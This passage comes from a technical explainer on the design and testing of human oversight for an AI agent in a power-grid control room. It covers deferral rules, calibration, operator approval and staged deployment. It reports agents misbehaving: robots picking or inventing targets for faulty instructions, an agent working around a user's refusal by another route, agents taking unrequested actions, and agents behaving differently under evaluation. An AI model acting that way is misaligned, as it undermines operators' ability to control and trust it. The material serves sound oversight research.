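The operator's error rate also has to come from cases about as hard for the agent as the one it is deciding. Suppose an operator errs in 20 of 1,000 overloads, and 14 of those errors fall among the 200 overloads that are hardest for the agent. The operator's error rate is 2% overall but 7% on those 200, and using the higher rate lowers the threshold from 0.89 to 0.84. False meter readings could cause this pattern by misleading both the agent and the operator.

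Engineers can train a model to predict and defer at the same time. Lin and colleagues report that Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common training objectives based on confidence may not lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data. Adding "defer" as an extra answer the model can choose solves this. Training still requires records of what the operator would have decided, including in cases the agent could have handled alone.

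The expert can also be another model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) defines the cost of deferring as the expert's error plus a consultation fee. In this standard formulation, the system uses the expert's answer unchanged, but a control room could still run the operator's answer through the physical check before a breaker moves.

A question takes longer to get answered when others are already waiting. If each answer takes two minutes and three questions are ahead in the queue, a new one takes eight minutes, which is most of the time available in the overload case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this delay. Its rule is to defer when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the expected loss from adding another question at the current queue length. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer. On a grid, this would remove the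 safeguard when the operator is busiest, so the fallback controller should take over instead.

### Deadlines

In the overload case, the fallback controller has to take over by minute 5. If the operator needs two minutes to answer, the agent must ask by minute 3. After that, it can only act or hand over to the fallback.

Suppose the fallback safely relieves the line but causes a loss of 15 units, and the agent is 80% confident in option B. Acting has an expected loss of 20 and asking has an expected loss of 11, so the agent should ask. If the expected loss from waiting rises from 5 to 20 and the agent's confidence stays the same, the expected loss from asking rises to 26 and the fallback becomes the best choice.

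*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) examines a similar trade-off, in which waiting for a study improves the information but lets some options expire. It compares acting now, taking the same action later, and choosing later with the new information. Suppose option B has an expected loss of 20 now and 23 in a minute, while a one-minute study would allow a choice with an expected loss of 12. The delay adds 3 to the expected loss, but the information then reduces it by 11, so the agent should run the study. Now suppose option B expires within that minute, so that attempting it later has an expected loss of 100, and the best remaining choice after the study has an expected loss of 30. The information still reduces the expected loss by 70, but the delay adds 80, so the agent should act at once.

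### Why equal risk can call for different responses

The probability of failure describes what happens if the agent continues. To decide whether to intervene, the control room also has to know what would happen if someone else took over. The *intervention advantage* measures the difference:

advantage = expected utility if someone intervenes now − expected utility if the agent continues

In the example below, a failed plan loses 100 units and bringing in the operator costs 9.

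| Moment | Success if the agent continues | Success if the operator takes over | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first switching step | 70% | 95% | +16 |
| After one wrong switching step | 50% | 70% | +11 |
| After a second line has tripped | 5% | 10% | −4 |

The risk is highest in the last row, but by then the operator can rescue very little, so an alarm that waited for a 90% risk of failure would be accurate but useless. Lin and colleagues make the same point about irreversible steps, where help is most useful before the agent commits and may lose value as side effects accumulate. They also explain that a simple risk threshold gives the right decision when the only alternative has a fixed payoff, as in Chow's rule, because the advantage of that alternative then rises with the risk.

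Some researchers have designed agents to seek help early. In *ReDAct* (2026), which uses simulated environments where mistakes can be permanent, a small model passes a single action to a larger model when the small model is uncertain. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the handover as a problem of when to stop. The method keeps updating an estimate of the smaller model's eventual success as that model works, and weighs how harmful an error would be against the expense of using the stronger model.

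Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often equal risk calls for different responses. They replayed runs of two small agents in the household simulation ALFWorld. From the same point in a run, they let the agent continue, handed the task to an expert, or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, and the predicted risk did not distinguish the first group from the second.

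Recalibrating the agent's confidence with Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the resulting decisions. The same type of predictor, with the same inputs, did better when trained to predict the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure. The average loss compared with the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

They also used 300 new tasks to test a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions. It handed 35% of the tasks to GPT-5.4 and had a success rate of 45%. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% and had a success rate of 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of only 40%, so more help did not always produce better results.

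The gain may be smaller in a control room. In the experiment, success earned one point, failure lost one and quitting earned zero. Even the better controller scored only 0.03 points more than quitting every task at the start. A household robot can often stop safely, but an overloaded line keeps heating after the agent quits. The improvement was also small on mathematics and factual questions, where the intervention was a second attempt by the same model. A utility would also need a simulator to try every response from the same state of the grid.

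Interventions can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, define *r* as the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues and *d* as the share of successful runs that it derails. Interventions help overall only if the agent's original failure rate exceeds

*d* / (*r* + *d*)

In one study, a small model trained to predict an agent's failures reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. With one version of this system, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA questions fell from 64% to 38%. In a pilot on ALFWorld with another agent, the interventions turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and about 56% of successful runs into failures. At those rates, interventions help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time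 without them. This agent failed 89% of the time, so they were expected to help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before deploying such a system. But in each repetition of their pilot, only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention, so the 56% is a rough estimate. A utility whose agent rarely fails would instead have too few failures to estimate how many an intervention could rescue. The experiment tested warnings and reversals, so it doesn't show what happens when a skilled operator takes over.

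### Asking a question or collecting data

Asking the operator helps when the agent doesn't know what the operator wants, while gathering more data helps when it lacks a fact about the grid. Lin and colleagues point out that searching documents cannot settle what a person meant, and that asking people for facts they may not know wastes their time.

The content moderation system by Bachar and colleagues also responds differently to the two kinds of doubt. It sends cases without enough evidence to senior reviewers, while unclear policies prompt a change to the guidelines or further training. A control room could send an unclear switching procedure to the engineers who write the procedures, but the agent would still need an answer from the operator during the overload.

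To choose among possible questions, the agent can calculate how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty about the operator's intention:

information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

Under the expected-information rule, the agent picks the question with the largest expected information gain and asks it only if that gain is large enough to justify asking. Suppose an instruction has three possible meanings, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Asking "Do you mean the first?" gains 1 bit on average and asking "Do you mean the third?" gains 0.81 bits, so the agent picks the first question.

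A larger gain in bits doesn't always lead to a better decision. If acting on the wrong meaning causes a loss of 100, guessing the most likely one has an expected loss of 50. Either of these questions would reduce that to 25. Asking "Which of the three do you mean?" would reduce it to zero if the operator answered correctly. The question and the wait add a loss of 9, so the net reduction would be 41. A question about which crew will repair the line tomorrow might gain just as many bits but wouldn't reduce the loss, because the answer wouldn't change the action. A control room should therefore rank questions by how much they reduce the expected loss.

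The agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to look up more data. Suppose the breaker needed for option B has a 20% chance of being under repair, which would make B a wrong action. Checking the maintenance record adds a loss of 1 unit and could avoid an expected loss of 20. Asking the operator would add a loss of 9, and the operator might have to look at the same record. If the record is out of date, the operator or a crew at the substation is a better source.

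### Robots that proceed when they should ask

An agent can follow these rules only if it recognises that something is wrong with a request. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RoboAbstention, a benchmark of 6,069 instructions for robots. Each instruction comes with one of 1,250 images from five collections of robot and first-person scenes. The correct response is always to withhold the action, by pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

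The benchmark has eight categories of faulty instruction. An instruction may refer to a missing object or give a description that fits several objects. It may leave out essential details, depend on personal taste, contradict itself, or assume something false about the scene. It may also require something physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard in a cup, or a sense that the robot lacks, such as smell. A vision-language model described each scene, and a rule-based program then found possible faults and filled in instruction templates.

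Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six main models tested, but withheld action on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed to plan for robots, did so on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when an object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. In most of the ambiguous cases, the models picked one of the matching objects. A switching agent that did the same might pick one of two breakers that both match the operator's words.

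GPT-5.4 withheld action even less often at higher reasoning settings, perhaps because it found more ways to work around the fault in the instruction. Its most common failure was choosing arbitrarily among possible targets (964 cases). In another 430 cases, it invented a target that the image did not support.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when to withhold action and an example for each category. The rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The low scores under the original prompt therefore don't show that the models couldn't recognise the faults.

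But the benchmark contains no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The improved prompts may have caused many needless questions, which these results don't measure. A control room would need to test with both faulty and valid instructions, then weigh the consequences of each kind of error.

The tests also used still images, with no robot in motion and no conversation after the first reply. Only 50 instructions were physically impossible to carry out, and mistakes in the scene descriptions could have led to incorrect labels. None of the scenes came from a control room or a plant.

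### Combining resource risk with the model's uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes setting an agent's permissions before it starts a task. In task-based access control (TBAC), an agent receives only the permissions that a task needs, and only while the task lasts. Ordinary versions rely on a list of known tasks, but in this design a second language model acts as a judge and writes a set of permissions for each new task.

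Every tool has a fixed risk score, and a task's risk is the highest score among the tools it uses. The judge estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, for example from how much its proposed permissions vary across repeated runs. In the paper's example, a security officer must approve the task if its risk exceeds 8.0 or the judge's uncertainty exceeds 0.6.

In one scenario, an agent's task is to isolate a hacked database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5, restoring the backup has a risk of 7.0, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. The task exceeds both thresholds, so a person reviews it and grants permission for ten minutes. In the other scenario, an agent reads sales leads and posts a summary. The highest risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the task automatically.

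Separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty can produce odd decisions. A task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 would be approved automatically, while a task with a risk of 9.5 and an uncertainty of 0.01 would need a person. If the scores were true losses and error probabilities, the expected loss of the approved task would be about 49 times as high. Multiplying risk by uncertainty would avoid this, but an overconfident judge could then approve the most dangerous tasks. Separate thresholds prevent that because low uncertainty can't offset a high risk.

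Taking the highest score also ignores how risks add up. A task with ten switching operations, each with a risk of 7.0, has the same score as a task with one.

Fleming and colleagues invented both scenarios and ran no experiment. They leave it to future work to calibrate the judge's uncertainty and to stop attackers from manipulating the scores. The judge also calculates the task's risk by finding the highest score, which an ordinary program could do without the chance of a language-model error.

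### Restricting whole classes or judging each action

A control room can forbid an agent to take certain kinds of action alone, however high its confidence estimate. Lin and colleagues say this complements judging each step, because a coarse but reliable restriction may limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are inaccurate. Several estimates were inaccurate in the customer-service tests by Oh and colleagues.

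The case for a restriction is strongest when a mistake would cause a very large loss. Suppose an agent proposes disconnecting customers and reports a confidence of 0.98. If it is right 98% of the time, acting alone loses 20 units on average and asking loses 29, so acting alone saves 9. If it is right only 85% of the time, acting alone loses 150, which is 121 more than asking. The control room would be risking 121 units to save 9, so it should have strong evidence that the reported confidence is accurate before letting the agent act alone.

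A higher threshold requires more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's accuracy exceeds 0.53, the threshold for generator changes, engineers need five independent cases without an error. For the substation's threshold of 0.89 they need 26, and for the 0.971 required for disconnecting customers they need 102. If there is one overload a week and disconnection is right in 5% of them, observing 102 such cases would take about 39 years.

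Judging each action helps when the danger depends on the circumstances. Opening a breaker may be harmless in the morning and cut off a hospital in the afternoon. Under a ban on opening breakers, the agent would have to ask the operator both times. A list of forbidden commands can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent that isn't allowed to disconnect customers might open two breakers, each permitted separately, and leave a district without power.

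Engineers can avoid some of these problems if they define the classes by the commands' effects. The power-flow check could calculate whether a command, together with those already carried out, would leave any customers without supply. If so, the agent would need the operator's approval, whatever its confidence. For all other commands, it could use the expected-loss threshold. This arrangement depends on an accurate model of the grid, and it needs a separate rule for when the operator doesn't answer. The control room has to decide in advance whether the fallback controller may disconnect customers when that is the only way to save the line.

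## Presenting uncertainty to the human operator

Asking the operator prevents a mistake only if the operator answers correctly, so the rule for when to ask includes the operator's error rate. Suppose the agent refers 100 proposals, of which 30 are wrong. An operator who approves everything lets all 30 through, so the control room has answered 100 questions without preventing a single mistake. An operator who rejects everything stops the 30 but also blocks 70 good proposals while the line keeps heating. The way an agent presents its doubts can make operators more likely to approve or more likely to reject.

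### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use automated systems. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to use it, or approve its advice without trusting it.

*Over-reliance* means following automation more than its accuracy warrants, and *under-reliance* means following it less than its accuracy warrants. Lee and See call these "misuse" and "disuse", which are older terms. In one of their examples of misuse, pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In an example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected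 automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

An operator's trust can also match an agent's average accuracy without matching its accuracy on each type of task. Suppose an agent is right about 95% of generator changes and 65% of switching orders. An operator who expects it to be right 80% of the time on both will check too many generator changes and too few switching orders. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, which resembles poor discrimination in a confidence score.

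*Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, an operator follows wrong advice, such as approving option B (reconfiguring the substation) when the breaker is under repair. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the agent did not flag it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* made an error of this kind. Better requests can reduce errors of commission, but they can't help when the agent never refers a proposal to the operator.

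### Experiments on showing a model's doubts

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 lay participants eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimate. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the argument, or highlights on the words to which the model had given a low probability.

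Highlighting doubtful words raised the rate at which people agreed with the model to 73%, from 67% without any uncertainty display. The increase was about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Showing a percentage for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers.

Percentages for separate steps did not change agreement either, but they discouraged checking. Participants opened a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without the percentages, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without outside sources. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. In a control room, a detailed breakdown of the agent's uncertainty could similarly stop an operator from calling the substation to check.

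How uncertainty is worded can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. This does not show that words work better than numbers. A control room may need both, because one operator could read "probably safe" as 0.6 and another as 0.95, and neither could tell from 0.8 alone what to check.

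*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the situation an operator faces when an agent refers only its doubtful cases. An AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a language model, and its confidence was the share of repeated runs that gave the same verdict. The system judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was 0.62 or less. The majority vote of lay participants was correct on 71.3% of those 280, so referring them to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

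Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, averaging 72 participants each. People working alone were right on 69.3% of the doubtful sentences. Showing people search results and source quotations raised this to 73.3%. This evidence improved accuracy when the system's verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

Showing people the system's verdict and confidence, in addition to the evidence and its reasoning, made them over-rely on it. They judged 84% of sentences correctly when the system's verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This happened even though the confidence values were fairly well calibrated.

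The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, unaided participants' accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer detectably improved accuracy on the doubtful ones, and the full display with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A display that helps new operators could therefore hinder experienced ones.

Other experiments also suggest that persuasive explanations are risky. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people were worse at recognising wrong AI answers when a language model wrote the supporting information than when they had the source document. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared two ways of explaining warnings about attacks on drones. Agreement with the system was 74% without explanations, 86% with a dashboard and 89% with a conversational interface. Accuracy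 rose from 62% without explanations to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the conversational interface, so decisions were slightly worse with the interface that led to more agreement. Participants rated their trust in the two interfaces almost identically.

There is much less evidence from trained operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and 92 participants with chemical-engineering training, some of whom also knew control-room work. One of its four groups had an AI system to support decisions. The study varied the support each group received, but not how that support displayed uncertainty. The effects of displaying uncertainty could be smaller in a control room, because a grid operator can recognise an implausible power flow, while lay participants can't do the same with an unfamiliar medical claim. Time pressure could instead make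 the effects larger.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends training operators to interpret uncertainty and to act conservatively when it is high. For a hydrogen leak, that means triggering a safety barrier. The conservative choice is less obvious on a power grid, because disconnecting customers protects the line but harms the people who lose power.

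### Ninety questions in a shift

Suppose the agent makes 600 proposals in a 12-hour shift and refers 15% of them. The operator receives

600 × 0.15 = 90 questions, or one every 720/90 = 8 minutes.

If each of the 90 questions takes two minutes to answer, they fill three hours of the shift. They won't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, each has a 22% chance of being followed by another within two minutes. If a storm causes 30 of them to arrive in one hour, answering them takes the entire hour.

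Plant engineers already have limits for alarms, which also interrupt operators and require a response. Emerson, a control-system supplier, reports that the main industry guidelines set the maximum manageable long-term average at 12 alarms an hour. The agent asks 7.5 questions an hour, which would leave room for only 4.5 alarms. A question about a switching order may also take more thought than an alarm whose response is already written down.

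Average alarm rates don't show how bad the worst periods are. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident, according to the industry group Human Performance Oil and Gas (HPOG). HPOG warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list in an emergency. They would then also miss an important question from the agent.

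HPOG also describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity. An agent's questions might likewise have only a few causes. If an out-of-date outage schedule leads to 30 of the 90 questions, updating it would reduce the workload by a third without letting the agent take more risks.

Attention can also decline when almost every request deserves approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a blog post by Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The operator in the control-room example would reach the 50th question after 6 hours and 40 minutes. Coding requests usually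 come much faster, so attention might decline more slowly in a control room.

Engineers can use the agent's calibration to check whether operators approve too much. Suppose the agent refers 90 proposals in a typical shift, all with a calibrated confidence below 0.90. On average, more than nine of them should be wrong. An operator who approved 97% would reject about three, so even if all three were wrong, at least six wrong proposals would be approved.

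Operators who receive fewer approval requests do not necessarily review them more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked it to do. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of these unauthorised actions. Another group set rules in advance and received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unauthorised actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because the second group saw only actions that their own rules had not settled. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so asking operators whether they feel in control would not reveal the problem.

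### What a usable request contains

A request to "open breaker 12" gives an operator little basis for a decision if it omits what opening the breaker would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same fault in software agents. Of 290 reported problems, 31 involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. Eighty volunteers recruited through social media made 960 decisions about an agent's office tasks. Half of the requests were unsafe, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file it had built from private data.

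| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Command, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval included zero. The statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

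If 18 of the 90 questions in a shift concerned unsafe proposals, an operator with the rates in the table would approve about ten of them when shown the short description and about four when shown the consequence. When shown the consequence, the operator would also reject about ten harmless proposals instead of six. Trained operators would probably have different rates, but they would face the same trade-off.

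A usable request in the overload case needs five things: the options, the physical effect of each, the source of the doubt, the time left, and what happens without an answer. Suppose the agent sends it at minute 2. The power-flow model used earlier gives these effects:

| Option | Predicted load on the line | Chance it stays above 100% | If one of the two paths then fails | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
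| A: shift 100 MW of generation | 98% | 28% | Other line at 140% | 5 minutes |
| B: reconfigure the substation | 97% | 19% | Other line at 160% | 2 minutes |
| C: disconnect 100 MW of customers | 98% | 28% | Other line at 140% | 1 minute |
| D: none of these | 112% | Over 99% | Other line at 160% | None |

The rest of the request could read:

- **Source of the doubt:** The maintenance record for the breaker in option B is a day old. There is a 20% chance that the breaker is under repair, in which case B will not work. The substation crew can confirm this by telephone. Two meters with separate communication links agree on the overload.
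- **Time left:** Answer by minute 5, three minutes from now.
- **Without an answer:** The fallback controller shifts 86 MW of generation, finishing at minute 9.3. This brings the line to just under 100% and disconnects nobody.

This request omits the agent's preferred option and its overall confidence. Jain and colleagues' results suggest both could cause over-reliance in doubtful cases. The control room could reveal them after the operator makes an initial choice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, although the extra step takes time. The probabilities in the table describe the grid, so the operator needs them to compare the options.

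According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids used in a grid control room, gives operators several plans to choose from for relieving congested lines.

The operator should also be able to change a proposal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes software that lets people approve, edit or reject an action. If there were still six minutes left, an operator could raise the shift in option A from 100 to 120 MW, but the physical check would have to run again on the new command. A rejection also needs a clear scope. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. In a substation, rejecting option B should also stop the agent from producing the same power flows with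 different breakers.

### Whether an approval step adds safety

Safety engineers already count an operator's response to an alarm as reducing risk. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a class of alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten if the operator takes the appropriate action. A reduction of that size would leave about two of the 18 unsafe proposals in a shift. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues keep people involved in decisions that affect a nuclear plant because automated responses often fail to account for the wider situation, but they acknowledge that operators also have limited visibility and attention.

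Anthropic's test supports the opposite view. According to Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. At those rates, human approval would let through 15 or 16 of the 18 unsafe proposals, and the classifier would let through two. Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the commands came from software development. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people can be selective when a request contains something substantial to assess.

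The two sides are partly describing different tasks. An alarm usually has a known response, and the operator can check other instruments. A person approving a long computer command may have no practical way to predict its effects. An operator who has only the agent's reading of 112% can't tell whether it is false, no matter how long they study the request. An approval step is most likely to help when the operator has independent evidence and enough time to use it.

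The overload request meets both conditions, because the operator has three minutes and can telephone the substation. If the operator had 20 seconds and no second source, relying on the physical check and the fallback controller would be safer than a hurried approval. Operators could still set limits in advance, such as how much generation the agent may shift. A legal requirement that a person approve the action does not make that person more likely to notice an error.

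*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when reviewers routinely approve an agent's proposals without examining them, the agent is more autonomous than its official settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and sometimes showing them a wrong proposal that the system will block. If operators approve most of these test proposals, engineers should set the agent's limits as if nobody were reviewing its actions.

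## Testing the arrangement before and during operation

Engineers can test whether operators catch errors by showing them wrong proposals that the system will block. They also have to test the rest of the arrangement, including the agent's confidence, the physical check and the fallback controller. CISA recommends starting with simple tests on separate infrastructure, then moving to realistic systems with *hardware in the loop*, in which real equipment operates on a simulated process. The agent should enter production only after these tests, and at first for further testing.

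The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases and withdrawing both after failures. It does not specify what error rate should trigger an increase or a reduction, so a control room has to set its own limits.

### From replay to wider action

| Stage | Measure | Evidence needed to move on | Sign to go back |
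|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Accuracy, calibration and AUROC of the first decision | Confidence matches accuracy in every group that engineers chose in advance | A new model, prompt or tool restarts the tests here |
| Simulation with injected faults | Unsafe commands released, change in confidence, time of fallback | No unsafe command in enough independent runs, and the fallback finishes in time | A fault that no safeguard catches |
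| Running beside operators without acting | Reviewers' verdicts on the agent's proposals | Live results match the simulated ones in every season | Live accuracy or confidence differs from the simulation |
| Limited action | Errors in unassisted actions, fallback takeovers | The upper limit on the error rate is below what the losses allow | Too many errors, or one attempt to exceed its authority |
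| Wider action | The same measures for each class of action | Each new class passes separately | The same signs, applied to that class |

In a replay, the agent receives the records of a past overload in the order the control room received them. Engineers have to remove information added later, such as a correction to the outage schedule. They can score the agent's first decision this way, but not many of the later ones. If the operator changed generator output but the agent would have reconfigured the substation, the remaining records describe a grid the agent would never have seen.

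In a simulator, the agent has to deal with the results of its own actions. Engineers can simulate each overload twice, once normally and once with a fault such as a stuck meter, a late solver result or an old outage schedule. Suppose the old schedule lowers the agent's accuracy from 90% to 60%, but its mean confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. Confidence has then fallen only a tenth as much as accuracy, so the control room needs a separate rule for old schedules, such as an age limit.

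CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. Hardware tests can reveal delays that don't appear on a virtual controller. If commands took two minutes longer than expected to reach the generators, a fallback that started at minute 5 would finish after the line's deadline, at minute 11.3 instead of 9.3.

Simulated results may also be too good because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns. The Centre recommends varying when tests are run and whether other agents are present.

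In the third stage, the agent receives live data and writes proposals that nobody carries out. CISA's preferred network design suits this stage because the operational network sends data out without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. Operators shouldn't see the proposals, because seeing them could influence their own choices.

The agent and the operator can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement rate does not measure the agent's accuracy. Suppose they choose the same option in 340 of 400 cases, and reviewers find that both were wrong in 17 of those 340, which leaves 323 correct. If the agent was also right in 25 of the 60 disagreements, its accuracy is (323 + 25)/400, or 87%. Reviewers who examined only the disagreements would miss the 17 shared errors.

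Limited action could mean letting the agent shift up to 20 MW of generation by itself. If the losses from errors are acceptable at an error rate of up to 5%, engineers might withdraw this permission after six errors in a block of 40 actions. An agent at that limit would have a 1.4% chance of losing permission in a given block, while one whose error rate had tripled to 15% would have a 57% chance. Withdrawing permission after five errors would raise the chance to 4.8% for the first agent and 74% for the second.

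The wider action stage allows the agent to take more serious actions, adding one class at a time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A control room that followed this advice would not let an agent disconnect customers, however well the agent had performed in earlier stages.

### Splitting the results

An agent can be calibrated on average and still be dangerously overconfident during storms. Suppose it states a confidence of 0.90 for each of 1,000 proposals, and 900 are correct. If 94% of the 800 proposals made in mild weather are correct but only 74% of the 200 made during storms, the agent is overconfident by 16 percentage points in the conditions where mistakes are most damaging.

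Engineers should therefore split the results in several ways:

- **By step**, because the forecasts that Lin and colleagues tested became overconfident late in a run.
- **By season**, because demand and line ratings change with the weather.
- **By equipment state**, because a generator or breaker under repair removes options that the agent may be used to choosing.
- **By severity**, because many correct decisions in mild overloads can hide a few wrong ones in severe overloads.

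Splitting the proposals by every factor at once leaves too few cases in each group. Five steps, four seasons, three equipment states and three levels of severity make 180 groups, so 1,000 proposals would average fewer than six per group. If engineers tested each group at the usual 5% level, about nine would look miscalibrated by chance even if every group were well calibrated. Engineers should choose a few combinations in advance, such as storms with a line already out of service, and use simulation to add cases to them.

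### Runs that the agent never finished

When a policy stops doubtful runs, engineers cannot see how those runs would have ended, and they need that evidence to judge the policy. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 runs, and the control room stops 300 of them because the agent's confidence is low. Of the 700 that continue, 644 (92%) succeed.

This figure doesn't show whether stopping the other 300 was sensible. If 52% of them would have succeeded, the agent's success rate without the policy would have been 80%, and the policy prevented many failures. If 90% would have succeeded, most of the interruptions were unnecessary. The records look the same in both cases, because nobody observed what the agent would have done next.

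Handing the stopped runs to an operator creates another distortion. If the operator completes 285 of the 300 successfully, the whole arrangement succeeds in 929 of 1,000 runs. Engineers who credited all 929 to the agent might conclude that it needs less supervision, although the operator completed almost a third of them.

Where continuing is harmless, such as during an offline study, the control room can let a random tenth of the doubtful runs continue. Each of those 30 runs then represents ten stopped ones. If 16 succeed, the estimated success rate without the policy is

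(644 + 10 × 16) / 1,000 = 80.4%

The margin of error is about five percentage points because 30 runs represent 300. For actions that could harm customers, engineers have to finish the doubtful runs in a simulator instead.

The same problem affects recalibration, because a conversion fitted only to completed runs doesn't account for outcomes from low-confidence runs. If the control room later lowers its threshold, the agent will act on cases where engineers have never tested its confidence.

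### New conditions and new model versions

Calibration can fail even if nobody changes the model. For example, new protection settings might make option B (reconfiguring the substation) wrong in cases where it used to be right. The agent would see familiar measurements and state the same confidence as before, but that confidence would no longer match the outcomes.

The software around the model can also change. Zhang and colleagues list the scaling of software services and updates to the deployment process as sources of uncertainty in multi-agent systems. A new prompt, solver or message format could change an agent's scores, so engineers should treat the calibration as specific to the whole configuration.

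A more accurate model can cause more harm if the control room keeps the old threshold. This example compares two versions on the same 1,000 cases, with a threshold of 0.94 for acting alone:

| Version | Overall accuracy | Proposals above 0.94 | Accuracy above 0.94 | Unassisted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 400 | 97% | 12 |
| New | 88% | 800 | 91% | 72 |

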